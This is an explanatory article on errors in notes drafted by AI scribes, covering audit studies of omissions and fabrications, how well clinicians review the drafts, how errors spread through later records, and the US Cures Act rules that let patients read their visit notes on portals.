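# Patients reading their own records as a check on errors in AI-generated notes

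## Visit notes, patient portals and AI scribes

A visit note is a clinician's written account of a consultation, kept in the patient's medical record. Until recently clinicians wrote these notes themselves, by hand, keyboard or dictation. Many now use an AI scribe, software that records and transcribes the conversation and drafts the note with a large language model, the type of AI behind ChatGPT. The clinician reads the draft, edits it if needed and signs it. In the United States the patient can usually read the signed note soon afterwards on a patient portal, the secure website or app where patients see their records and message the practice.

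Suppose a woman tells her doctor that she does not have chest pain, but the AI scribe leaves out the "not" and lists chest pain among her symptoms. The doctor skims the draft and signs it. When she reads the note in the patient portal, she is well placed to catch the mistake. How useful this check is depends on whether patients do catch such mistakes and whether the record is then corrected.

Gordon (2026), *I'm a human doctor with human intelligence*, a family physician's account of working with an AI scribe, describes the confusion of "I do" with "I do not" as a known and alarming fault of these products. Digital Trends' *UK health advocates warn AI transcription tools could put patients at risk* gives a third-hand account of a similar error in England, relaying a Guardian report on findings by Healthwatch England, an independent body that represents patients of the public health service.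 An AI tool working from the summary of an MRI scan recorded that a patient had demyelination, a serious nerve condition that can point to multiple sclerosis, when the scan result was "null demyelination", meaning none. Healthwatch England found that patients themselves were catching errors of this sort.

### What a note contains and who relies on it

Much of a medical record consists of structured entries such as laboratory values, but the visit note is free text. It usually follows an order that medical students learn as SOAP, an acronym that Mondaq's *Double Checking Doctor Notes* spells out. "Subjective" is the history the patient reports, "objective" is what the clinician finds on examination and in tests, "assessment" is the diagnosis or a list of possible diagnoses, and "plan" covers prescriptions, referrals and follow-up. An error in one part can make another look wrong. If the history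 includes chest pain that the patient never had, a plan without any heart tests looks negligent to the next doctor who reads it.

The next doctor to see the patient is the most obvious user of the note. It informs later appointments, specialist referrals, prescriptions and emergency decisions, and safety researchers quoted in HealthDay's *Trump And Kennedy Seek To Relax Safeguards For AI Healthcare Tools* (2026) worry that doctors will act on wrong information that a colleague failed to catch. Insurers use the record to decide how much to pay for a visit, so an inaccurate note can change the bill or cause trouble in an audit. Courts may read it too. The clinician is responsible for the contents, whoever drafted them. According to Gordon, most scribe companies have doctors sign a user agreement that makes them liable for everything they enter in the record.

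Software also uses clinicians' notes, and increasingly so. In *Ambient AI Scribes as Emerging Infrastructure in the Learning Health System*, Togunwa and Platt (2026) list hospital dashboards, quality measures, models that predict which patients are at risk, and newer AI tools among the systems that take in these notes. They argue that errors from AI scribes could spread through these systems unseen, because such errors may be more uniform than a clinician's own slips and harder to notice on review. As an example of bad input, they cite the Epic Sepsis Model, which predicts a life-threatening reaction to infection. It missed many cases and raised many false alarms at Michigan Medicine, which they attribute partly to variation in documentation. No AI scribe was involved in that failure, so it supports their argument only by analogy. Eileen Kim, a clinical informatics specialist whom Gordon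 interviewed, describes a more direct route, in which one AI tool writes a mistake into the chart and a second tool draws on the chart and repeats it.

Medical notes were unreliable before AI scribes. Handwriting is hard to read, dictation software gets words wrong, and clinicians copy old text, including its mistakes, from visit to visit. An AI scribe changes the kind of error and perhaps the number. With or without one, the patient is the only reader of the note who was in the room, apart from the clinician who signs it and sometimes a relative.

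### From the recording to the portal

Gordon first asks whether the patient is comfortable with the scribe and, if so, starts an app on her own smartphone and lays the phone on the desk. Practices commonly accept a spoken yes, KFF Health News reports, though the law on recording conversations differs from state to state. Louisiana requires a spoken disclosure before the recording starts, and Rhode Island requires notice to the patient and a review of the note, according to PYMNTS's *As AI Listens In on Doctor Visits, States Are Writing the Rules*. A patient can also ask the doctor to pause the recording for something sensitive. The doctor has to add anything from the pause to the note later, along with anything she saw or felt but didn't describe aloud.

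The audio then goes to the software company's servers, where speech recognition turns it into a transcript and assigns each remark to a speaker. Assigning speakers is harder when a relative is also in the room. Many products work only in English. *Beyond human ears*, a review of the risks of AI scribes, distinguishes products that process speech during the visit from those that process it afterward. Even small mistakes at this stage, such as a missing "not" or a sentence assigned to the wrong person, can reverse the meaning.

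Next a language model converts the transcript into a note in the specialty's usual format. *The Ethics of AI Scribes as Epistemic Agents* describes this as extracting the key clinical details and arranging them in a structured draft. The draft is a summary that leaves out most of what people said, and it can be wrong even where the transcript is right. One of Gordon's patients had metastatic cancer but did not believe it, even after many conversations with her, his oncologist and his surgeon. The software's draft simply recorded that he had been misdiagnosed, though every word of the transcript may have been accurate.

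The draft is ready soon after the appointment ends, within seconds for Eric Boose, a family physician at Cleveland Clinic whom KFF Health News interviewed. The text appears directly in the electronic record system if the scribe is part of it; otherwise, the clinician has to transfer it by hand.

After an AI scribe drafts a note, the clinician reviews and edits it. *AI Scribes in Health Care* (Leung, Coristine and Benis, 2025), an editorial in a medical informatics journal, places current practice in the second of three stages that an earlier group of researchers predicted. In the first stage, people write notes with the help of dictation and templates. In the second, software helps turn conversations into summaries. In the third, software documents visits on its own and involves a human only for exceptions. As long as practice stays in the second stage, the safety of the note depends on how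 well the clinician reads it.

Clinicians differ a good deal in how they review drafts. Gordon reads every draft carefully and almost always edits it, even when the facts are right, to make her reasoning clearer. Paul Boyer, a psychotherapist at Kaiser Permanente, told KFF Health News for the HealthDay story that he and his colleagues kept having to correct drafts that missed the emotional tone of a session. Kim fears that doctors with too many patients won't have time to review drafts adequately. The HealthDay story also cites a study of five hospitals in which the heaviest users of scribes saved more than half an hour of work a day. That saving is a large part of the appeal, and careful review reduces it.

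Patients normally see a note only after the clinician signs it and it becomes part of the medical record. Federal rules now call for rapid electronic access, and SFLCN's local news guide *AI Is Listening in the Exam Room; Here's What Patients Should Know* estimates that a signed note usually appears on the portal within a day or two, and sometimes the same evening. Patients usually never see the draft, so their reading is a check only on the signed note.

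Patients usually don't see the transcript or hear the audio either. Both stay in the software company's system, and Gordon writes that most companies delete the recording after a set period to protect patients' privacy and to protect doctors from lawsuits. If a patient and clinician disagree about a sentence in the note, the patient can check it only against memory, and once the recording is deleted, the clinician has only memory to rely on too. Some researchers value the recordings because they would allow a direct test of how accurate AI-generated notes are.

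### How patients came to read their notes

The last step, release to the portal, is older than AI scribes. Patients in the United States have long had a right to view their records, but few saw their notes because providers rarely offered them. Portals showed laboratory results and medication lists but left out the clinician's prose. This began to change with a one-year trial in 2010 and 2011. *Evaluating the impact of patients' online access to doctors' visit notes* (Leveille, Walker and colleagues, 2012) describes the trial's design. The practice of letting patients read their visit notes online took the name OpenNotes from the trial, and "open notes" is now the general term.

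The trial included 114 primary care doctors and about 22,000 patients registered on the portals at three sites: a Harvard teaching hospital in Boston, a health system in rural Pennsylvania and a county hospital in Seattle that served many poor and homeless patients. The investigators knew that many doctors would hesitate, so they decided against a randomised trial. They invited every eligible primary care doctor and, in Boston and Pennsylvania, used those who declined, together with their patients, as the comparison group. Between 19% and 87% of the doctors joined, depending on the site, and they could exclude individual patients without giving a reason. The trial therefore tested open notes among willing doctors and the patients they had not excluded, under more favourable conditions than exist now.

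The investigators asked patients and doctors about possible benefits such as better understanding, better recall of the care plan and a stronger sense of control, but none of the benefit items mentioned the accuracy of the record. Errors came up only in the doctors' questionnaire, under risks to the practice, where doctors rated their agreement that "patients will find significant errors in the notes". A decade and a half later, news guides to AI scribes urge patients to look for errors in their notes.

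After the pilot, the three sites gave patients access to notes by nearly all their clinicians in primary care and the medical and surgical specialties, according to *OpenNotes After 7 Years*. In *The Views and Experiences of Clinicians Sharing Medical Record Notes With Patients*, 74% of surveyed clinicians with experience of sharing notes agreed that it was a good idea. US federal law later made access the national default. Dutch law requires electronic access to records, but *Anticipated Benefits and Concerns of Sharing Hospital Outpatient Visit Notes With Patients* describes the inclusion of free-text notes as the controversial part. Sweden has opened even psychiatric notes to patients. In *Open Notes in Swedish Psychiatric Care (Part 2)*, 41.5% of the professionals who answered the relevant question reported that no patient had ever talked with them about the contents of the record. All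 of these studies concern notes that clinicians wrote themselves.

### How many clinicians use AI scribes

The best current estimate is that a little under three in ten US physicians use AI scribes or similar tools. Doximity, an online network for medical professionals, surveyed its physician members twice and found that the share using voice-based documentation tools such as AI scribes rose from 20% in spring 2025 to 29% in the winter of 2025–26. The respondents were members who chose to answer, and the company warns that its findings may not generalise to all physicians. Doximity also has its own AI tools, so it has an interest in the results. AMA's *2026 Physician Survey on Augmented Intelligence* (2026), which the American Medical Association ran in January and February, found that 28% of physicians used AI to document billing codes, charts or visit notes, up from 21% in 2024. This is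 close to Doximity's figure, but the agreement is loose because the AMA's category is wider than AI scribes.

Large health systems are further along in adopting AI scribes. Kaiser Permanente provides one to more than 25,000 doctors, other practitioners and pharmacists, according to KFF Health News, and Cleveland Clinic used one in more than 3.5 million patient encounters in its first year, according to PYMNTS. Clinicians who have a scribe use it for only some visits, and *Accelerating ambient AI scribe enterprise-scale deployment*, an account of the Cleveland Clinic rollout, links this variation to how much they gain from it. Since the 29% figure is a share of physicians, the proportion of notes on US portals that began as AI drafts is probably well below it.

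### Drafts, signed notes and two kinds of error

Here, the draft is the text the software produces, and the signed note is the text the clinician has approved and the patient sees. A residual error is one that remains in the signed note, whether it began in the transcript, the summary or the clinician's own editing. If a doctor corrects a patient's age in the draft, as Gordon has had to do, that mistake does not become a residual error. A later reader often cannot tell where an error came from. Gordon comes across wrong information in records all the time and finds it hard to know how much of it came from AI.

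Two types of error recur in AI-generated notes. An omission leaves out something relevant that people said or did in the visit, and a fabrication adds something that nobody said or did. Togunwa and Platt cite research that found both, with notes giving details of physical examinations that had not taken place in the visit and leaving out safety-relevant symptoms. Fabrications are usually called "hallucinations", but writers also use that word for information that is merely incorrect or incomplete, so "fabrication" is more precise.

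A perceived error is something that a patient believes is wrong in the note, whether or not anyone has checked it. When OpenNotes, the research group named after the trial, reports that one in five readers of clinician-written notes had found a mistake, it is counting perceived errors. These only partly overlap with residual errors, because patients overlook real mistakes and sometimes object to true sentences. If Gordon had signed the draft unchanged, her patient with metastatic cancer would probably have seen nothing wrong with it, since it recorded what he believed. He would be likely to report an error in the accurate note.

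## The errors AI scribes leave in notes

Some AI scribe errors are so absurd that any reader would notice them. Meijer and de Jong (2026), in *Transforming Cardiology with AI*, describe a scribe at their Amsterdam hospital that turned the stomach medicine pantoprazole into "plantenzorg", Dutch for plant care. Most of the errors that researchers have collected are harder to spot because they read like ordinary medical prose, and often only someone who remembers the visit can recognize them.

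### What goes wrong

In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) ran the same consultations through three commercial AI scribes and compared the notes with the transcripts. Some errors were omissions. In one consultation, the doctor told the patient that the symptoms suggested gastroenteritis, but the note included the resulting advice without the diagnosis. The next doctor would see a plan with no reason for it. All 53 findings of this kind came from a single product, so the cause is probably that product's note format.

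AI scribes can invent details when part of a recording is inaudible. In one consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies is inaudible, but the note records a definite allergy to aspirin. Aspirin is an early treatment for a suspected heart attack, so a false allergy record could lead a doctor to withhold it. In another case, the patient's name is inaudible and the note gives it as "Gemzar", a brand of chemotherapy. Fox and colleagues did not count how often the products left an unclear item blank, so we can't tell from these cases how often a scribe guesses.

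Drug errors may involve the wrong drug or the wrong amount. One patient took ibuprofen for menstrual cramps, but the medication list had nifedipine, a blood pressure drug that nobody had mentioned. In another note, the skin cream Cetraben became cetirizine, an antihistamine taken by mouth. A third patient could take up to two 500 mg paracetamol tablets four times a day, but the note gave half that dose.

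A scribe can also attribute information to the wrong person. *Quality of Clinical Notes Created by Ambient Listening Generative AI* (Taylor, Jost and colleagues, 2026) describes two such errors in drafts from a pilot at the University of California, Davis. One draft listed a spouse's anxiety medication as the patient's, and another attributed the clinician's comment about side effects to the patient. In the audit by Fox and colleagues, one note recorded that a patient's mother had had cancer, when it was the patient's grandmother.

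In one of the stranger cases, a doctor suggests a thumb spica, a splint that holds the thumb still, then immediately takes it back: "sorry yeah not a thumb spica we're gonna brace your arm". The note reads "Thumb spica applied". The software recorded a withdrawn suggestion as the final decision, which isn't quite a fabrication because the doctor did mention the splint. Two of the three products made this mistake, but only in this one consultation, so Fox and colleagues describe it as a kind of error and give no rate for it.

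AI scribes can also record plans as things that have already happened. They recorded a heart tracing as done in the clinic that day when the patient still had to book it with reception, and a choice between two antibiotics as prescriptions for both.

Some notes record physical examinations that never took place, which is easiest to prove when the consultation was by telephone. In one call, the doctor says they would normally examine the patient at this point but cannot, yet the note has a physical examination section describing the rash. Two products made this error, across ten consultations in all. The details usually came from the patient's description, but a later reader will take them for the clinician's findings.

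### How many drafts contain errors

The audit by Fox and colleagues used 142 consultations, none of them with a real patient. Clinicians and actors recorded 57 of them in the UK, 45 came from a collection of simulated American visits, and the researchers wrote the other 40. The three products turned these into 565 notes, since one product wrote two versions for each consultation. An AI model then checked every note twelve times, usually for one kind of error at a time, and flagged 13,678 possible errors. It discarded those it rated unimportant, which left 5,898. Two AI models from different developers then checked each of these against the full note and transcript, with instructions to reject it if they could defensibly do so. A third model settled disagreements. In the end, 618 findings remained, many of them duplicates, and 177 of the 565 notes (31.3%) had at least one.

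The share of notes with an error ranged from 21% to 42% between products. Fox and colleagues warn against ranking them, partly because two products listened to audio while the third worked from a transcript. None of the three had access to a patient record, which would normally supply the patient's name and sex. Without the invented identities and dates, the overall share falls from 31.3% to 24.8%.

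The researchers work at Composo, which sells tools for evaluating AI systems and stands to gain if buyers worry about error rates. They declare this interest, used none of the company's products in the measurement, and published their instructions to the models and all 618 findings so that outsiders can check the work. Two doctors, one of them unconnected with the study, also judged samples of the candidate errors without knowing which ones the models had upheld. The doctors agreed with 32 of 33 verified findings, but they also judged all 13 of the rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Either the models rejected many real errors, or doctors who are asked to check a flagged error tend to accept it.

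To find out how much the verdict depended on the instructions, Fox and colleagues reviewed the same candidates again for 115 of the notes, using the same model and evidence. This time they told the model to keep anything a reasonable reviewer would want corrected before the note entered the record, even if it was minor or arguable.

| Reviewer and instruction | Suspected errors upheld | Notes with at least one error |
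|---|---|---|
| First model alone, strict | 9.3% | 27.8% |
| Second model alone, strict | 17.8% | 54.8% |
| Both models and a tiebreaker, strict | 10.3% | 27.8% |
| First model alone, lenient | 79.0% | 96.5% |

The share of notes with an error therefore runs from 28% to 97%, though the notes are identical. Much of the difference comes from matters of judgement. The models upheld 4.3% of complaints that text was under the wrong heading when given the strict instruction, and 88.5% when given the lenient one. Fox and colleagues do not claim that either end of the range is the true rate. The strict figure is more useful for patient safety because it counts errors that two sceptical reviewers could not explain away, but it leaves out many that a careful doctor would still want to fix.

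Strict review lowers the count of omissions more than the count of fabrications. Reviewers can check a suspected fabrication against the transcript, but whether a missing fact belonged in the note is a matter of opinion. The strict panel upheld 24.6% of suspected fabrications and only 6.1% of suspected omissions. When the researchers re-examined 40 of the rejected omissions, they found that ten of the facts appeared elsewhere in the note. Omissions made up 23% of the verified findings, compared with 54% to 86% of errors in the earlier audits that Fox and colleagues list.

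One of those earlier audits, *Accuracy and Safety of AI-Enabled Scribe Technology* (Biro, Handley and colleagues, 2025), was a simulation at MedStar Health, an American hospital group. It used scripts made from recordings of 11 real outpatient visits. A researcher playing the patient and a medical resident playing the doctor read each script aloud while one of two commercial scribes listened, and the resident then looked for errors in the draft. Of the 44 drafts, 31 (70%) contained errors, 127 in total. Omissions were 83% of one product's errors and 54% of the other's. The residents had just read the script, so they knew what the draft should contain, which a doctor reviewing notes at the end of a clinic can't count on.

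The UC Davis pilot, which involved real patients, is closer to real practice. In July and August 2024, 31 volunteer physicians used a scribe for 7,545 notes and rated 356 of the drafts for errors. They found an omission in 18% of the rated drafts, a fabrication in 11.5%, and in 9.3% something from the conversation that the software had misattributed or included by mistake. They also scored each error from 0 to 5 for the harm it could do if left uncorrected. Only 19 drafts had an error scored 4 or 5, which is the basis for the statement that 94.7% were free of significant errors.

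That figure is less reassuring than it seems. Errors scored 3 did not count as significant, but they included a false statement that a patient was taking methadone and an unsupported history of osteoporosis. In 32% of the drafts, at least one error lowered the score. The physicians were judging drafts of their own visits, typically about four hours later, and a doctor who has forgotten part of a conversation won't notice that it is missing. Most rated fewer than the 20 drafts they had agreed to assess.

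### Difficult recordings and purchasing tests

*Ambient AI in primary care* (Blease, Kharko and colleagues, 2026) reports an August 2025 survey of British general practitioners, 141 of whom used AI scribes. When asked which consultations produced more errors, 38% named those with several patients or carers in the room, 35% named complex medical histories and 31% named patients whose first language was not English. These are early users' impressions, which nobody checked against the notes.

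Interpreters can also introduce errors that end up in the note. In *Propagation of Interpreter Errors by Ambient AI Scribes*, researchers staged visits in which the interpreter made 20 planned mistakes. One scribe carried 11 of them into the note and the other 12. Of the ten mistakes in interpreting the patient's words, one scribe carried over eight and the other all ten. A doctor who doesn't speak the patient's language can't catch such a mistake, because the doctor understood only the interpreter's version.

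Buyers of AI scribes don't always give accuracy much weight. The Auditor General of Ontario's *Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Ontario Government* (2026) describes how Supply Ontario, the province's purchasing agency, tested products from companies seeking approval to sell scribes to health-care providers. It sent every company the same two simulated recordings, and medical professionals compared the resulting notes with the recordings. The notes from all 20 approved vendors contained errors. Nine products fabricated information, such as a statement that there were "no masses found" or a referral for therapy that nobody had discussed. Twelve recorded a different drug from the one the doctor prescribed. Seventeen left out key details of the patient's mental health problems in at least one of the two notes, and six did so in both.

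These are counts of products, so the twelve vendors with a wrong drug do not mean that 60% of notes from AI scribes have one. With only two recordings, the test can show that a product can make an error but gives little evidence of how often it does. The results may also make the products look better than they are, because vendors produced the notes on their own premises. They had to attest that they had not edited the notes, but the auditor points out that they could have run the recordings several times. Accuracy accounted for 4% of the total score, with no minimum, so a vendor could score zero for it and still win approval.

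### Comparisons with notes that people write

Doctors make mistakes too, so an error rate for AI drafts is little help in judging whether the software has made records worse. UW Medicine's *AI scribe tools produce lower quality medical notes compared to human clinicians* (2026) describes a 2026 study by the Veterans Health Administration, the US health system for military veterans. In the study, 11 AI scribes and 18 human note-takers, among them physicians, pharmacists and nurses, wrote notes from recordings of five standardised primary care visits. Thirty raters scored the notes on accuracy, thoroughness, organisation and other qualities without knowing which came from software.

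The human notes scored higher than the AI notes in all five cases. According to epocrates' *AI ambient dictation falls short of human notes in primary care* (2026), the human notes averaged 42.2 out of 50 for a visit about chest pain, against 34.8 for the AI notes. For a visit about back pain with background noise, the averages were 43.8 and 20.3. NEJM Clinician, which summarises research for doctors, adds that two of the other visits included accented speech and that in one the patient and clinician wore masks. So the recordings were deliberately difficult, but the people worked from the same audio as the software.

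The note-takers had no patient in front of them and no full waiting room, so they may have written better notes than they do on a normal day. The scale is also a weak measure. Fox and colleagues cite a 2017 test in which paired ratings of the same emergency department notes barely agreed. The Veterans study had six raters score each note, which helps with this problem, but quality scores don't show how many errors a note contains.

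By contrast, a much smaller comparison favoured the AI notes. *Performance, acceptability, and impact of ambient listening scribe technology* compared 18 pairs of outpatient notes, each with one note by a clinician and one by an AI scribe. The AI notes averaged 37.06 out of 40, against 34.6 for the clinicians' notes. They gained most on thoroughness and organisation but scored slightly lower on accuracy (4.67 against 4.83 out of 5). Eighteen pairs are too few to be conclusive, but the result fits the complaint that AI notes look complete and tidy even when a fact in them is wrong.

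### What remains after the clinician signs

All these figures describe drafts. A literature search found no study that counted the errors that remain in AI-scribe notes after signing. Fox and colleagues did not measure which errors clinicians catch when they sign, and they call such a study the obvious next step. In *AI Scribe Safety*, a letter to a medical informatics journal, Sorin and Klang (2026) ask researchers to follow errors from the draft into the signed note and beyond.

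Clinicians correct a lot. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* examined the changes to drafts from 200 visits. Clinicians most often edited facts: orders for tests and procedures (40.0%), symptoms (30.3%), prescriptions (27.3%) and diagnoses (25.9%). Style edits were rarer (7.2%). The facts that clinicians edited most are the kinds that scribes get wrong in the audits, so review is doing some good, but the edits don't show which errors clinicians missed.

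Other clinicians change nothing. At UC Davis, physicians left 143 of 960 notes (14.9%) exactly as the software wrote them, according to the vendor's editing data. In *Ambient AI Scribe Implementation in an Ambulatory Setting*, a study of one medical group, clinicians reported that 104 of 494 notes (21.1%) needed no editing before they submitted them. A doctor may leave a note unedited because they did not read it, or because they read it carefully and the draft was good. The UC Davis data cannot distinguish these cases because the 960 notes with editing data and the 356 rated drafts came from separate sources.

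If the 143 unedited notes had errors as often as the rated drafts did, about 46 of them went into the record with some error and about eight with a serious one. The real numbers are probably lower, since doctors are more likely to leave a draft alone when it is right. Edited notes would add to the total, because a doctor can fix one mistake and miss another. Physicians also differed widely in how much they edited, changing on average between 1.9% and 69.3% of the words.

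The British survey by Blease and colleagues is consistent with this. Of the 141 users, 32% said they found errors often or always, and 57% said they corrected errors often or almost always. Some of the remaining 43% may rarely have found errors, while others may have noticed errors but left them uncorrected, especially if they thought them trivial.

According to *For the record*, a review of AI documentation in dentistry and other fields, human review cut clinically significant errors in notes made by speech recognition, an older technology, from 63.6% to 7.8%. Speech recognition mistakes are usually visible as wrong words, but an AI scribe can also leave things out, and there is no reason to expect human review to catch omissions as well. The paper also reports that clinicians took an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each AI draft in simulations. At that rate, a doctor who sees 26 patients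 a day, as most of the British users do, would spend nearly two hours editing.

### Why omissions are hard to notice

Biro and colleagues attribute the difficulty to the difference between recognition and recall. A wrong drug is on the screen, and the doctor only has to recognise that it is wrong. To notice an omission, the doctor has to remember something from the visit unprompted and then realise that it isn't in the note, which is harder after seeing several other patients. The patient has only one appointment to remember, so she might notice omissions that the doctor misses.

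Doctors notice some omissions. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes* (2025), 279 physicians answered an open question about their experience with scribes, and they frequently complained about incomplete lists of symptoms. In *Evaluating the Usability, Technical Performance, and Accuracy of Artificial Intelligence Scribes*, all six products tested left out words or information at least once. Evaluators still rated the notes from every product good or excellent, so a note can seem fine overall but lack an important symptom.

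Software does not yet detect omissions well. Fox and colleagues report a companion study in which they gave AI models the transcript and the note and asked them to find problems. The models reliably distinguished notes with added or altered content from clean ones, scoring 0.79 to 0.94 on a measure where 0.5 is chance. For notes with something missing, they scored 0.50 to 0.63. A more elaborate method, which lists every fact in the transcript and looks for each one in the note, still caught only a quarter to a third of the notes with omissions.

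Experience with a scribe may make clinicians less careful. Fox and colleagues cite a workshop held by the British medicines regulator, where participants described clinicians checking less as a product proves reliable. Meijer and de Jong found that the quick scan they normally give a junior doctor's note was unsafe for AI drafts, because they did not expect the kinds of mistake the software makes. One draft contained the line "Advice: continue chemotherapy" after a heart patient had only described having had cancer. They now think doctors must read every line before signing.

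Few rules ensure that doctors check the drafts. Ontario's doctors had guidelines for doing so, but they did not have to confirm in the software that they had checked. The Auditor General recommended that vendors add this step. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026), a Canadian think tank, reports that the government says it has acted on some of the audit's recommendations. A confirmation would record the doctor's claim to have read the note, but a hurried doctor could click the button without reading it.

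### How an error gets into later notes

Copying old text into new notes is widespread. Fox and colleagues cite a 2010 study that put duplication between successive notes in hospital records at 54% to 78%. An error in a signed note can therefore reappear in notes that other clinicians sign, and each repetition makes it look better established.

Sorin and Klang describe how an AI scribe's mistakes could spread. If a draft omits a patient's breathlessness, the next clinician may not know that she ever mentioned it. A wrong dose may pass into the next medication list. If the reason for a plan is missing, a later clinician may continue it without knowing why. The letter did not go through peer review and contains no measurements, so it does not show how often errors spread.

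An error like the false aspirin allergy would probably last longer than some others, because later doctors have little reason to question it and by then may have nothing to check it against. At the Amsterdam hospital, for example, the system deletes the recording after a week.

Newer scribes could repeat errors in the way Eileen Kim described, because they read the patient's existing record while drafting the note. Meijer and de Jong value this feature. When a doctor says only "diuretic", the software can look up the prescription and write furosemide 20 mg once daily. Access to the record should prevent many of the invented names and drug mix-ups that Fox and colleagues found. But if the dose in the record is wrong, the software can copy it into the new note even if nobody mentioned a dose during the visit.

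## Immediate access under US law, and how many patients read their notes

A patient who reads her note soon after the visit can point out a mistake before other clinicians copy it. Patients in the United States can usually read their notes that soon because of the 21st Century Cures Act, which Congress passed in 2016. Under the older right of access in HIPAA, the 1996 health privacy law, providers could charge a fee for copies and usually had 30 days to respond, as Blease, Salmi and colleagues explain in *Patients, clinicians and open notes* (2021). By the time a copy arrived, the patient might have forgotten much of the visit, and another doctor might already have relied on the note.

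The Cures Act instead prohibits information blocking, which is conduct likely to interfere with the access, exchange or use of electronic health information. Congress left the details to the Department of Health and Human Services, whose health IT office, known as ONC, wrote the regulation (45 CFR Part 171) and publishes answers to questions about it. The rule took effect on 5 April 2021, five months later than planned because of the pandemic.

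### Who has to comply

The prohibition applies to health care providers, to companies that develop or offer certified health software, and to the networks through which providers exchange records. Certified software has met ONC's technical criteria, and providers have a strong reason to buy it because they need it to take part in a Medicare programme that affects their payments. The prohibition covers a company that builds an AI scribe into its certified record system, but would not normally cover one that sells only a scribe and has no certified product. A clinic has to comply whichever kind of company supplies its scribe.

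Whether conduct counts as information blocking also depends on what the organisation knew. Under the statute, *Information blocking* (U.S. Code, 2019), a developer or network is at fault if it knows, or should know, that a practice is likely to interfere with access. A provider is at fault only if it knows that the practice is both likely to interfere and unreasonable. If a software update hides new notes from patients for a week, the developer can't excuse itself by saying it never thought about the effect on patients. A small clinic that installed the update without realising what it did has probably not committed information blocking.

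### Which notes the rule covers

For the first 18 months, the rule covered only the types of data on a standard federal list. The Indiana State Medical Association's guide *Information blocking* lists the eight types of note and report included: consultation notes, discharge summaries, histories and physicals, imaging reports, laboratory reports, pathology reports, procedure notes and progress notes. Most visit notes were therefore covered from the start. Since 6 October 2022, the rule has covered all electronic health information, including every kind of clinical note, unless an exception applies.

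The legal definition of electronic health information doesn't depend on whether a doctor typed a note or software drafted it, or on the doctor's specialty. The American College of Physicians' *Things to Know about Information Blocking* lists psychotherapy notes among the few exclusions. HIPAA limits that term to a therapist's notes about a counselling session, kept separate from the rest of the record. An AI scribe's summary of a therapy session that goes into the ordinary record isn't excluded just because a therapist signed it.

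### What "immediate" means

The rule doesn't give providers a deadline in hours, though people often describe it as requiring immediate access. ONC decides case by case whether a delay interferes with access. ONC's *FAQ Topics* (2021) gives examples of delays that probably would. One is a policy of holding back laboratory results, for any length of time, so that the doctor can review them or tell the patient in person first. Another is when a patient logs in to a portal and can't find information that the provider already has. A third is a delay in sending records to an app that the patient has authorised.

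Some delays are acceptable, such as when staff need time to retrieve information by hand and move it from one system to another, or when a state law requires a provider to wait. ONC says that a wait required by state law is not information blocking, although a provider that delays longer than the law requires could still be at fault. ONC also says that if a provider could answer a request sooner and chooses not to, the delay may be information blocking even when the patient gets her records within HIPAA's 30-day deadline.

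A clinic that uses AI scribes might want to hold every signed note for two days so that a second person can check it for errors. By the reasoning in ONC's example about laboratory results, that hold would probably interfere with access, even though its purpose is sensible. The clinic could instead have the second person check the draft before the doctor signs it.

The rule does not require providers to send anything to a patient who hasn't asked, and ONC says that "proactive" release is not a concept in the regulations. Once a patient asks for her information, ONC expects the provider to respond promptly, so she may see a test result at the same time as the doctor who ordered it. In practice, looking for the note on the portal counts as asking, since ONC treats missing information there as a likely interference.

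Providers don't have to tell patients that a new note has arrived. According to ONC, stopping text or email alerts would usually not be information blocking. A clinic can therefore comply with the rule even if a note listing a false drug allergy goes unread on the portal for years.

### When a provider may withhold a note

The regulation has six exceptions that let a provider refuse or delay a request. eCFR's *Exceptions That Involve Not Fulfilling Requests*, in the government's online edition of federal regulations, lists them. They cover the prevention of harm, privacy, security, requests that the provider can't feasibly meet, software maintenance, and legal risk connected with reproductive health care. A provider that meets all the conditions of an exception is safe from a finding of information blocking. ONC's *Information Blocking* explains that falling short doesn't automatically count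 as information blocking, and that the government then judges the practice on its facts.

The exception for preventing harm is the most relevant to visit notes. The provider must reasonably believe that withholding the note will substantially reduce a risk of harm to the patient or another person, and it must withhold no more than necessary. It must follow a written policy that it applies consistently or, if it has no such policy, decide based on the facts of the case. The harm must also be serious enough for HIPAA to permit a refusal. When a patient asks for her own record, that means a danger to someone's life or physical safety, so a doctor can't withhold a note just because it would upset her.

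A clinician who has treated a patient may decide that seeing the record would put that particular patient at risk. Blease, Salmi and colleagues give the example of a patient who says a controlling partner might read her notes, and they consider it justified to block access temporarily in such a case. Where HIPAA or another law lets the patient have the decision reviewed, the provider must respect that right.

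The exception also covers harm from data that a provider knows or reasonably suspects belongs to a different patient, has been corrupted by a technical failure, or is wrong for some other reason. If a clinic discovered that an update had made its AI scribe swap drug names, it would have a good argument for holding the affected notes until someone corrected them, because a wrong drug can endanger a life. But knowing that AI scribes sometimes make mistakes would hardly justify holding every note, since the provider may withhold only as much as the risk requires.

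The right to read a record doesn't include the power to change it. The exception for infeasible requests lets a provider refuse a third party that wants access in order to modify the information. A patient can therefore have an app collect her notes, and perhaps look for mistakes in them, but the clinic doesn't have to let the app's maker write corrections into the record. If the clinic refuses, it must give its reasons in writing within ten business days.

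### Drafts, transcripts and recordings

A patient who disagrees with a sentence in her note may want the AI draft, the transcript or the recording, since any of them could help show where the mistake came from. Whether she can have them under the rule has no simple answer, and ONC's answer about draft notes in January 2021 was "It depends".

ONC explained that a draft may not be suitable for release until the clinician has finished it, but if someone uses it to make decisions about the patient's care, it counts as electronic health information and the rule applies. For example, if a doctor leaves a draft unsigned on Friday and a colleague reads it on Saturday and changes the patient's treatment, the rule covers the draft. If nobody uses it before the doctor signs it on Monday, the rule probably doesn't cover it, and the patient has to wait until then.

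Recordings and transcripts raise a similar question, and the answer depends on HIPAA's definition of a "designated record set". In the law firm Bricker Graydon's copy of the text, *HIPAA Privacy Regulations*, the set includes medical records kept by or for a provider and any records the provider uses, even in part, to make decisions about individuals. A "record" can be any item that contains protected health information, so an audio file can qualify, as can a file on the software company's servers.

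A patient could argue that the company keeps the recording for the clinic, and that a doctor who checks the transcript before prescribing has used it to make a decision about her. The clinic could reply that it uses the recording only to produce the note, and that its doctors base their decisions on the note. Both arguments are plausible, and ONC's answer about drafts doesn't mention recordings. Her chances are better if the clinic's doctors go back to the transcript when they treat her. She also has to ask before the company deletes the file.

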